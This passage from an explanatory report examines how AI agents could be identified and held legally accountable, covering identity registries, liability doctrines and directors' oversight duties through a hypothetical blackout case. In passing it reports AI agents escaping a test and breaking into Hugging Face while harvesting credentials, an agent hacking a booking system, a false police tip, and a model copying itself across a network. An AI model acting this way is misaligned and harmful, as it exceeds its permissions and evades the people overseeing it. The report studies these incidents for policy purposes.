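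*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different problem, which is that knowing who owns an agent does not show whether it had authority to do what it did. In the paper's example, an agent called Alice makes payments for ACME Bank, and another called Bob manages money for Globex, one of the bank's corporate customers. With today's keys the two can connect and move money, but the limits on Alice's payments and Bob's instructions are recorded in documents and separate systems that neither agent can read during the transaction.

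Their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, attaches that authority to the agent. ACME registers Alice, and the public entry shows that an identified legal person is behind the agent but omits the name, which the registrar holds. ACME then sets out Alice's authority, including limits such as a payment ceiling, in a legal document that pairs ordinary language with code. Before each payment, software called a "legal interlock" checks that the running system is the registered one and compares the payment with the document. It can allow the payment, refuse it, send it to a human, or forward it to the system that holds Alice's current legal status. Globex has the same arrangement for Bob. Each company signs a record of the rules it applied and the decision it reached. Other software later compares the two records, so neither company has to trust the other's account.

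The design also covers short-lived helpers like the vanished Qwen models. If Alice creates a sub-agent, it gets its own entry under Alice's, with authority no wider than Alice's. The entry remains after the sub-agent is gone.

These checks can enforce only the rules that someone thought to write. On the night of the blackout, an interlock could have enforced a simple numerical limit on how many batteries may charge at once on one transformer. Without that limit, every command would have passed, and the system would have recorded the blackout without preventing it. Blycha and colleagues expect the combined records to show cases in which each step follows the rules but the whole does not. The records are compared after the event, except for actions that the parties have decided in advance must have joint approval.

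| | Workshop scheme | IDs for AI Systems | Autonomy Under Law Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets an identifier | An agent, linked to its principal | Each instance, such as one chat session | Each agent and each sub-agent it creates |
| When anyone checks it | When the other party chooses to | When the other party chooses to | Before each act that the rules cover |
| Who holds the principal's name | A registry or escrow holder | Depends on what the deployer attaches | The registrar |
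| Stage reached by late 2026 | Outline | Research proposal | Detailed design, with a simulation running |

### What exists and what is only designed

The basic tool is the digital signature. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message. Web browsers use signed certificates to check the identity of websites billions of times a day. Arbel and colleagues would apply the same method to agents. One agent would hold a master key and issue limited tokens to its copies, so that one copy could inspect network settings, for example, while another could spend up to $100. Each action would carry its token, which an investigator could trace to the master key and then to the owner. Office software such as Slack already manages staff permissions similarly.

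Companies can already sign and log what their agents do. But they have no common registry to check the signatures against, no agreement on what a profile contains, and in most settings no duty to check. Hadfield and colleagues describe current efforts as "early-stage".

Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes about half a dozen proposals to build on the domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Verisign, which runs part of it, has drafted two new kinds of entry that would help other systems find an agent. Identity Digital's DNSid would do more for accountability by giving an agent a lasting identity tied to a responsible body, even after a key or domain name changes hands. A project called Groundmark uses no central registry. Its agents sign their requests, and an identity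 service vouches for the operator and must publish how it checked. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, held a special session on the subject in July 2026 but had not yet formed a working group when the newsletter appeared.

CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* draws attention to the commercial interests involved. Companies that sell domain names would gain a large new market if every agent needed one, which is a reason to scrutinize claims that the domain name system is the natural place for agent identity.

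In Singapore's Parliament on November 4, 2026, the MP Tin Pei Ling called for a national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents, arguing that agents act on people's behalf and must be identifiable and accountable, according to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026). Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, replied that the government was developing safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and other countries, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). The government is also exploring using the domain name system to track AI systems, according to the newspaper Tamil Murasu (2026).

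The Autonomy Under Law Architecture is more developed as a design than in practice. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm agents do with and without the architecture's controls, but had published no results by November 2026. They also invite governments and companies to begin commercial discussions, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

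### Following the blackout back to its source

Suppose the energy-services firm had registered its battery agent, and the agent worked through several copies. One copy read electricity prices, another planned the charging, and a separate copy sent commands to the batteries in each district. The clinic's lawyers begin with the power company, whose records show that every battery on the transformer started charging in the same minute. Next they need activity logs, which record what a system did, when, and with which credential. The battery controllers' logs contain the charging commands and the identifier that came with them. A court orders the registry to reveal who is behind the identifier. The firm's own logs then show which copy sent the commands and which price the planning copy had used, and the data supplier's records confirm that the price was wrong.

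Tracing can fail at the controllers. If checks are optional and the building owners never switched them on, the controllers will have accepted commands from an agent with no identifier. The lawyers might still find the internet address the commands came from, which belongs to the cloud company, and ask a court to make the company name its customer. This is slower and works only if the cloud company kept the records and knows who its customer really is.

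A stolen credential is worse than a missing one because it leads to the wrong person. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe API keys as a main target of state-sponsored thieves, since a key gives lasting and often broad access. If an attacker had sent the charging commands with the firm's key, every log would have looked normal and pointed to the firm, because a valid signature proves only that someone had the key. OpenAI's agents collected passwords and other credentials inside Hugging Face, and could have left a similarly misleading trail if they had used them elsewhere. Companies can limit the damage by issuing access rights that expire when a task ends. The interlock's check that the running system is the registered one should also help, though Blycha and colleagues leave it to their simulations to determine how often stolen credentials would still get through.

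A registry of identities can't trace an act to a responsible person if there is no log of the act. Hugging Face kept detailed logs, but the controller in an office building's basement may overwrite its memory every few weeks. In the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, both sides of a transaction must submit a signed record. If either record doesn't arrive in time, the system notes the discrepancy against the principals of both, so the absence itself becomes evidence. The registry also links each entry to the one before so that nobody can quietly delete or alter one, but this doesn't help if nobody recorded the act.

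If the firm registered its agent abroad, the clinic may have to ask a foreign court for the name. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise each other's registrations, as they already do for companies. Blycha and colleagues propose that each country keep the register for its own people and companies, in a common format. A common format would let a building in one country verify an agent from another within moments, but it would not require a foreign registrar to hand over a name. Agreement on such a requirement looks difficult because, as Kurtz and Krawiecka argue, the European Union, the United States and China are writing incompatible rules for AI.

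The last place the trail can break is inside the firm. If all the copies share one identifier, the trail leads to the firm but doesn't show whether the price-reading copy accepted an absurd number or the planning copy ignored a warning. The clinic can still make its claim against the firm, but a regulator who wants to prevent the next blackout needs to know what each copy did. So does the firm if it hopes to pass some of the blame to the data supplier. Separate tokens or instance IDs would make this traceable. Hadfield and colleagues require any scheme to follow agents as they fork, copy themselves and merge, whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they do not explain how in their outline.

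### Privacy and cost

An identifier that leads to a person can compromise that person's privacy. Hadfield and colleagues compare the risk to that of a passport, which links to a record of where its holder has been, and they consider it greatest when one central registry holds everything. They propose collecting little data, using pseudonyms and keeping names in escrow. These measures protect the principal less well from the registry than from the businesses the agent deals with, because a registry operator that answers every query can work out which shops, clinics and banks the agent has visited. Blycha and colleagues reduce this risk by letting each business store a signed copy of the agent's public record and check that instead of querying the registry every time.

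The scheme could also burden people who don't use agents. If websites treat agents differently from humans, humans may have to keep proving that they are human, which Hadfield and colleagues count as a drawback.

Arbel and colleagues estimate that a single check takes 100 to 300 milliseconds, which no householder would notice. But an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds would be gone before the check finished, and one that calls a thousand services in a row would spend minutes waiting. Stored copies of the public records would cut the delay, but a business that relies on one may not see that the owner has just withdrawn the agent's authority. It therefore makes sense to require more of agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or order biological materials, as Hadfield and colleagues propose, than of agents that look up train times.

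### Who would register, and who never will

Hadfield and colleagues think their scheme could begin with industry adopting existing and proposed standards, with no new law or government body. Chan and co-authors argued that demand for IDs could lead companies to adopt them voluntarily. Banking gives this view some support. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley attributes this partly to the lack of an agreed way to verify an agent. An owner who wants an agent to use those accounts would have a good reason to register.

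Arbel and colleagues doubt that market pressure alone will make agents identifiable. A bank can turn away an unidentified agent, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no chance to refuse it, and neither did the clinic. Some agents will present false credentials. Some businesses that launder money or sell illegal goods prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Others will skip the check because it costs money and because they can't be blamed for what they never found out. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that take significant public actions to carry credentials, and require businesses to check them. Businesses that failed to check would face penalties, which might include shared liability. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach, whose plan Blycha and colleagues describe,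 would instead reward registration with legal protections and ask for a financial bond at the highest tier.

The clinic's case supports requiring checks, at least for agents that control physical equipment. The building owners had little reason to pay for checks, because a missing check was most likely to harm their neighbours.

Even a strict law would miss agents whose owners ignore it and agents that no longer have an owner. A model that copies itself onto other machines, for example, is unlikely to be registered. Blycha and colleagues accept that a copy of an open-weight model running on hardware outside the system would be controlled only where a participating business refused to deal with it. They cite an Anthropic test in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made breaking in trivially easy, so the test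 shows that a model can copy itself and keep running once it has access, but it is only weak evidence of how the model would fare against a well-defended network.

An agent that breaks into a system does not identify itself, so a registry would have done little to help Hugging Face. The false murder tip is a better case for registration. Claude submitted it through the normal channel, and a web form that asked automated visitors for an identifier could have given the police a way to find Anthropic the same day, provided that the agent was registered and identified itself honestly. Registration seems most useful for this large class of careless but ordinary behaviour, in which nobody is trying to hide.

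### From a name to a finding of fault

Suppose the clinic's lawyers have every name and every log. They know that the data supplier published a wrong price, that the agent acted on it, that the energy-services firm set no limit on simultaneous charging, and that the property company had asked for lower bills. They still do not know which party is at fault. Arbel and colleagues treat identification as a step that comes before deciding fault, and the law may then hold no human liable.

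A written record of the agent's authority would help answer part of this question. Blycha and colleagues argue that a company cannot credibly say it never contemplated an act when its own document defines what it did and did not contemplate. They limit this argument to disputes between the company and those it has dealt with. In negligence, courts ask what a reasonable person in the company's position would have foreseen, and a company cannot change that test by drafting a document. The clinic never dealt with the energy-services firm, so the document would not decide its claim. The document might still reflect badly on the firm if it carefully limited spending but did not mention transformers.

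## Who pays for the harm under existing liability law?

The clinic could bring several kinds of claim over its spoiled vaccines, each requiring it to prove something different. Few legislatures have written liability rules specifically for AI agents, so courts will mostly apply older law. In the United States this is partly deliberate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The same article quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warns that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". How far each is right depends on the type of claim.

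### Agency and vicarious liability

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The claimant has to show that the wrongdoer worked for the defendant, under its control, and committed a legal wrong such as negligence in the course of that work. An AI agent that runs batteries for an energy-services firm seems to fit this rule, since it does a job that the firm might otherwise give to a human dispatcher.

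Vicarious liability passes one person's liability on to another, but an AI agent has no liability to pass on. In law, an "agent" is a person who acts for someone else. The American Law Institute, whose "restatements" summarise US case law, regards a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The clinic would therefore normally have to show that the firm itself did something wrong. A court could extend the law by asking whether a human dispatcher who gave the same commands would have been careless, and making the firm pay if so. That would help the clinic a good deal, because a dispatcher who charged every battery on one transformer at the same minute probably would have been careless.

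Customers may not need vicarious liability, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* showed. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because he had not applied before flying. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts the airline's argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In February 2024 the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. The decision is a modest precedent because it came from a small-claims body that cannot bind other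 courts, and because the chatbot had only given a customer bad information.

### Negligence

Most claims over AI agents will probably be for negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

An outsider like the clinic may not even be owed a duty of care. After the 1977 New York City blackout, a 77-year-old tenant, Julius Strauss, sued the power company, Consolidated Edison, because he had fallen on unlit stairs in his building. The company had been grossly negligent, but its contract for lighting the stairs was with his landlord. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that the company owed him no duty of care on those stairs, because its liability might otherwise have no sensible limit. The same reasoning is a problem for anyone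 harmed by an agent at infrastructure scale, because the more people an agent can hurt at once, the more reason a court has to limit who may sue. Many American courts also refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss. The clinic can point to its ruined vaccines as physical damage, but a shop that lost only an evening's sales might recover nothing.

American courts sometimes use the Learned Hand test to decide whether a company was negligent. Under this test, a company is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, or B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a limit on simultaneous charging would have cost the energy-services firm $5,000, and without it there was a 1% chance of a blackout costing $2 million. The expected loss is $20,000,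 so the firm should have set the limit. For a general-purpose model that customers connect to thousands of tools, nobody has a good estimate of P. Norms of reasonable care for AI are also still emerging, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

Causation is even harder to prove, because even a well-built agent makes mistakes, and a developer can argue that the same error would have happened had it tested the model properly. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) proposes borrowing a solution from medical malpractice. When a doctor fails to give a treatment that works only for some patients, a court can award damages for the lost chance of recovery. Suppose proper testing had a 40% chance of catching the fault in the battery agent, and the clinic lost $100,000. The clinic would recover nothing under the ordinary rule,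 because testing would more likely than not have missed the fault, but it would recover $40,000 under the lost-chance rule.

Sometimes a claimant does not need the technical evidence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. Dozens of batteries charging in the same minute might support a similar inference against whoever controlled them. The inference would be much weaker against the model's developer, who never saw the batteries.

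### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with that argument, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt as an example.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill that became California Civil Code section 1714.46. They said courts might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation or another party's fault. The enacted text addresses this concern by allowing defendants to present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of anyone else.

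In the battery case, then, the energy-services firm could not tell a jury that the agent acted alone. It could still argue that nobody would have expected such a false price, that the transformer was about to fail anyway, or that the data supplier was mostly to blame. The clinic would still have to prove duty, carelessness, causation and loss. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that the bill would not make a claimant's case easier to prove.

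The argument about foreseeability matters most. Defendants in California can no longer use the defence that the agent acted by itself, but they can still argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what it would do, and in some cases this will have the same result. Matthias's worry about machines that nobody can predict therefore still applies under Californian law, although a defendant now has to show why a careful company would not have seen the danger.

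### Product liability

A product defect claim focuses on the product rather than on how careful the company was. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked brake disc, and the maker is liable however careful it was. For a design defect, the claimant usually has to show that the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, which involves much of the same argument as a negligence claim. The third kind is a failure to warn of a danger. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects claims that vendors did not tell deployers about the risks of an agent that enters other companies' systems on its own.

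An AI agent does not fit easily into these categories. The American Law Institute's restatement was written mainly for tangible goods, so a defendant may dispute whether software is a product at all. In September 2025, Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act to settle that question by classifying AI systems as products. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would let injured people and federal and state attorneys general sue developers. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that it would set back American AI and the economy.

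Even if an agent is a product, most of its errors come from training rather than a faulty part. Courts will therefore tend to treat them as design defects, and the developer's strict liability for manufacturing defects will seldom apply. Herbosch would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, so the developer would pay even if it had not been careless. This seems reasonable when a developer has mislabelled thousands of examples, for instance, but it would not help the clinic, whose loss came from a false price and a missing limit.

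Liability is also harder to assign when a product is built from other companies' parts. Srinivasan, writing in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that the law on component parts assumes someone chose the parts in advance. An AI agent, however, may choose another company's agent to help it during a task. A court would then have to decide whether the first agent's developer had "assembled" a product from components it did not know about.

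### Europe's new directive, and the one it withdrew

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 to replace rules from 1985, makes clear that software of every kind, including AI systems, is a product. It doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. A directive doesn't bind private companies by itself, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline will have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

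Under the new rules, a developer counts as a manufacturer and has to compensate people for harm from a defective AI system even if it took care. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company then has to rebut it. Manufacturers also remain responsible for updates and connected services that they control after the sale. The directive's introduction gives the traffic data in a navigation system as an example of such a service, and a battery agent's price feed looks similar.

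The clinic could not claim under the directive, because only human beings can, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A patient whose breathing machine stopped during the blackout could seek compensation, but a company that owned the spoiled vaccines could not. The directive also does not cover a product that its maker has not yet placed on the market or put into service, so it would offer little to the victims of an unreleased model that escapes from a test, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face.

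These victims have to rely on national negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made this easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Their discussion came amid renewed calls for legislation after that year's incidents with agents, some of which happened in testing. The presumption would have helped the clinic connect the firm's carelessness to the agent's commands, but the clinic would still have had to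 prove the carelessness.

### Contract

A party to a contract can sue for a broken promise, often without proving that anyone was careless. It has to show an agreement, a breach and a resulting loss. AI agents make the agreement harder to establish, because a company's software may have accepted terms that no employee ever saw.

American law mostly holds a company to the contracts its AI agents make. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, the lawyer David Hoppe (2026) sees a problem with digital wallets that agents control, because the agents can move money "without becoming legally responsible for what they do". Someone else has to be responsible, and may claim that the agent made a mistake.

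A Singapore case shows how a court might treat a deal made by software. In 2017 a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading programs to exchange coins at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the trader that had profited, sued. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim. The court reasoned that a program has no knowledge of its own, so it asked whether the programmer had known or expected that the program would trade on another party's mistake. This test works for a program that follows fixed rules. But the people who train a language model don't decide in advance how it will react to an absurd price, so a court can learn very little about a particular deal from what they knew or expected.

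Contracts will often determine which company in the chain finally bears the loss. Suppose the developer's terms limit its liability to the $50,000 in fees it received in the past year. If the energy-services firm has to pay the clinic and its neighbours $1 million, it can recover no more than $50,000 from the developer, unless a court refuses to enforce the limit. This is Nissenbaum's fourth barrier, ownership without liability, applied to AI. The limit doesn't bind the clinic, which never accepted those terms, but the clinic also has no contract to sue on.

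### Computer misuse and the problem of intent

When an agent enters somebody else's computer, the obvious American law to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which creates crimes and also lets victims sue. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), a victim in a typical civil claim must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

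Amazon relied on the Act against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for the user. In March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order on August 4. The judges noted that the agent takes screenshots on the user's own computer, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions on where to click, and that Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. They wrote that however advanced the agent is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user is the one accessing Amazon (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

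Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, with a message that an unauthorised agent breaches the conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

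That message is aimed at Amazon's own customers, and the ruling exposes them to legal risk too. If it is the user who accesses the site, the user may also be breaking its rules. Eric Goldman, a law professor, asks in comments added to McCarthy's post whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. The judges ruled narrowly and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for its agent's actions under other laws, including tort law. The result could also differ for an agent that runs on its developer's servers and connects to other sites from there, because the developer's own computers would be making the connection.

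Intent is harder to establish when an agent breaks into a system than when a shopper sends one to Amazon, because the shopper at least intends to visit Amazon. In an Australian case that Axios describes, a man told his agent to book him a place in a fitness class that was already full. The agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed somebody else, though nothing suggests that the man wanted a hack. If the agent is only a tool, its choice to break in would not count as anyone's intent under the American Act, so a prosecutor or victim would have to find a human being who meant to enter the system without permission. Even the part of the Act that covers unintended damage requires intentional access without authorisation.

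The Hugging Face break-in has the same difficulty, since no human directed OpenAI's agents to attack the company. A prosecutor might argue that a company intends the next break-in if it knows that its agents are breaking into other systems and lets them continue. That argument would be harder to make against OpenAI, whose staff had seen agents get round restrictions but did not know about Hugging Face. Weil's warning seems best founded here, at least for criminal law. The victim could still sue for negligence, but the rule against claims for purely financial loss could be an obstacle, because most of the cost of a break-in is staff time and new credentials.

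Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would replace the test of intent with a test of care in this kind of case. According to Stanciuc, the bill would make a developer pay if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack.

### Dividing a $10 million loss

Suppose a court finds that an agent caused a victim to lose $10 million, and divides the fault between the deployer (50%), the developer (30%) and the host (20%). The deployer is a small company with no money left, and its owners are normally not liable for more than they invested. How much the victim recovers then depends on whether general tort law, which is not specific to AI, makes the developer and host cover the deployer's share.

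Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The developer pays $3 million and the host $2 million, and the victim loses the other $5 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim can demand the full $10 million from any defendant, which may then ask the others to contribute. If the developer and the host divide the deployer's unpaid $5 million in proportion to their own fault, the developer pays an extra $3 million and the host an extra $2 million.

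| Rule | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Host pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $0 | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Joint and several, with the shortfall shared | $0 | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| Joint and several, if the developer is insolvent too | $0 | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |

Hosts dislike joint and several liability because, as the last row shows, a cloud company with a fifth of the fault would pay for the whole loss. But several liability leaves at least half of the loss with a victim who may have had no fault. Joint and several liability also gives a host a reason to ask whether its customers carry insurance before it lets them run agents with access to batteries or bank accounts.

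The rules vary widely among American states. In Texas, a defendant normally owes the full amount only if it bears more than half of the fault, so the victim here would recover $5 million. California uses joint and several liability for economic losses, such as damaged property, and several liability for losses such as pain and suffering. The EU's new directive makes companies jointly and severally liable when more than one of them is liable for the same damage. Under all of these rules, a company pays only if it is liable, and a host that only rented out machines, with no reason to suspect trouble, might bear no fault.

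### Should companies pay even when they took care?

Under strict liability, the clinic would have to prove that the agent caused its loss, but not that anyone had been careless. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill, which Stanciuc describes, would apply this rule to developers.

The economic argument for strict liability is that under negligence law, victims pay for harm that reasonable precautions don't prevent. If a fleet of agents still causes $1 million of damage a year after its operator has taken every reasonable precaution, the victims bear that loss, and the operator has no financial reason to run fewer agents or keep them away from risky jobs. Under strict liability, the operator pays and will run the fleet only if it is worth more than the damage. A developer can also spread the cost across its customers through its prices, as Herbosch points out, and is usually in the best position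 to make its model safer.

Herbosch nevertheless stops short of general strict liability. If a doctor relies on a chatbot's diagnosis instead of medical training, making only the developer pay gives the doctor no reason to be careful. The benefits of early AI systems may also go largely to people who never pay for them, for instance if today's imperfect driverless cars lead to safer ones later. A developer that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may hold back a system that would benefit society. This argument is more convincing for driverless cars than for an agent that trims electricity bills. It also supports subsidising useful systems, and a subsidy would not leave the clinic to pay for its own vaccines.

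American courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability on their own. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that judges will probably not impose it on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

Legislatures have already changed the liability rules for self-driving cars. The think tank interface cites the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is sufficiently autonomous. Under an earlier British law, from 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by a self-driving car and can then claim against whoever was responsible, so the injured don't have to trace the fault through a chain of suppliers. The arrangement depends on every car having an owner, a registration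 and compulsory insurance, whereas most AI agents have only an owner.

### Reading human fault from a system's design

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) keeps the requirement of fault but proposes a new way to find it. In its example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several ScraperBots, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots, and the user only asked for a report. Mukherjee and Chang think the agent's autonomy hides human choices in cases like this, and that the agent's design can reveal them.

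A court using Mukherjee and Chang's method would examine three features of the agent. It would treat the way the agent pursues goals as evidence of intent, its ability to predict the results of its actions as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care people took. The court would then draw a graph connecting the people, companies and AI systems involved, to trace how each influenced the harm and divide responsibility among them. Mukherjee and Chang call this a legal fiction and do not want AI systems to become legal persons.

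The method works best on safeguards. In the battery case, the graph would trace the blackout to the charging commands, and those commands to the person at the energy-services firm who connected the agent to dozens of batteries without setting a limit. A good lawyer might find the same person without a graph. The graph would be more useful in a case with several agents from several companies, because each side would have to say exactly which choice influenced which action. It could also protect a company that built sound safeguards if somebody else removed them.

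Agents' goals are much less reliable evidence of a company's intent. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a court that treated the agents' determination as evidence of OpenAI's intent would draw the wrong conclusion. The court could more fairly ask whether OpenAI should have foreseen the danger, which is a question of negligence. The method therefore doesn't really solve the intent problem in the hacking law, where a wrong inference could send someone to prison.

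### Is existing law enough?

Herbosch thinks today's agents resemble ordinary products more than most people assume, and that courts need targeted changes such as the lost-chance rule and a broader idea of manufacturing defects. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), Deven Desai and Mark Riedl similarly argued that the ordinary controls on how programs interact already restrain agents, and that humans should remain responsible for what agents do. According to Lee, Ryan and colleagues in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (2026), a white paper from Stanford's legal informatics centre also argues that autonomy alone should not create a responsibility gap.

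This view is largely persuasive for the battery case as it stands. One firm set the agent's goal and permissions and left out an inexpensive limit. If a court accepts that the firm owed the clinic a duty of care, it can find the firm negligent without a new theory of AI.

Srinivasan argues that this picture of one developer, one deployer and one user is already out of date. Suppose the battery agent had called a forecasting agent from a second company, and that agent had called a third. No human chose that combination, and the firm might not know which agents had worked for it. Each agent could have acted sensibly given the information it received from the others. AB 316 stops each company from blaming the autonomy of its own AI, but each can still present evidence that the others were at fault. Without a record of what passed between the agents, the clinic would struggle to show which company's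 fault had caused the blackout, and a court would have no basis for dividing the loss.

Srinivasan's remedies are more modest than her diagnosis. She would require companies to log every handoff between agents and give each agent an identity traceable to its developer. She would also have legislatures decide in advance how to allocate the loss, perhaps through joint and several liability or by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. These changes are also targeted, and Herbosch could accept most of them. There is also usually an earlier human decision to examine, because somebody allowed the first agent to choose its own helpers.

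A more basic disagreement concerns developers. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. Herbosch's longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), covers only systems that perform specific, targeted tasks, and he accepts that rapid progress may call for deeper reform. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not meaningfully confined to a specific task, so his reservation already matters. As models become more general, a developer can more easily argue that it could not have foreseen a particular harm, while the deployer argues that it could not inspect the model. If a court believes both, the victim bears the loss under negligence law, even when the logs are complete.

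## What does company law demand of the people who own and direct these systems?

Liability law mostly applies after a company's agent has hurt someone. Company law applies earlier, to the directors who oversee the business and the shareholders who profit from it. Its requirements for both are lighter than an outsider might expect. Directors must make an honest effort to watch for serious dangers, and shareholders normally risk only the money they put in.

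### How a company acts

A company cannot itself read a report or sign a lease, so the law treats some acts of certain people as the company's own. Directors make the largest decisions and appoint officers, such as the chief executive, who run the business and delegate work to employees. A contract binds the company if the person who signed it had authority to do so, or if the company led the other side to believe that person did. American courts also generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs. Legally, then, OpenAI probably knew from May 2026 that its agents were going online without permission, even if some of its leaders did not.

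An AI agent's purchases and messages usually count as the company's acts too, because the company chose to act through it. Deciding what the company knew is harder. If a human dispatcher at the energy-services firm notices an impossible electricity price, the firm knows about it. If an agent reads the same price and nobody looks at the log, a court may find that the firm did not know, unless the court counts the log as notice. The clinic could still argue that the firm should have known, but that would only show carelessness, which does not satisfy a law that requires knowledge or intent.

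Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. The statute gives no reason, but the usual explanation is that directors owe their duties personally, and a court can question a human being and order them to pay. A board may consult an AI system, but its members must decide for themselves. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that the law could let AI systems serve as directors or managers, though only once they have self-awareness and agency. Delaware's rule doesn't apply to limited liability companies (LLCs), a more flexible form that doesn't need a board.

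### The duty to keep watch

The main rule on directors' oversight comes from a lawsuit over Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of Delaware's Court of Chancery approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) cites his remark that a claim of this kind is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

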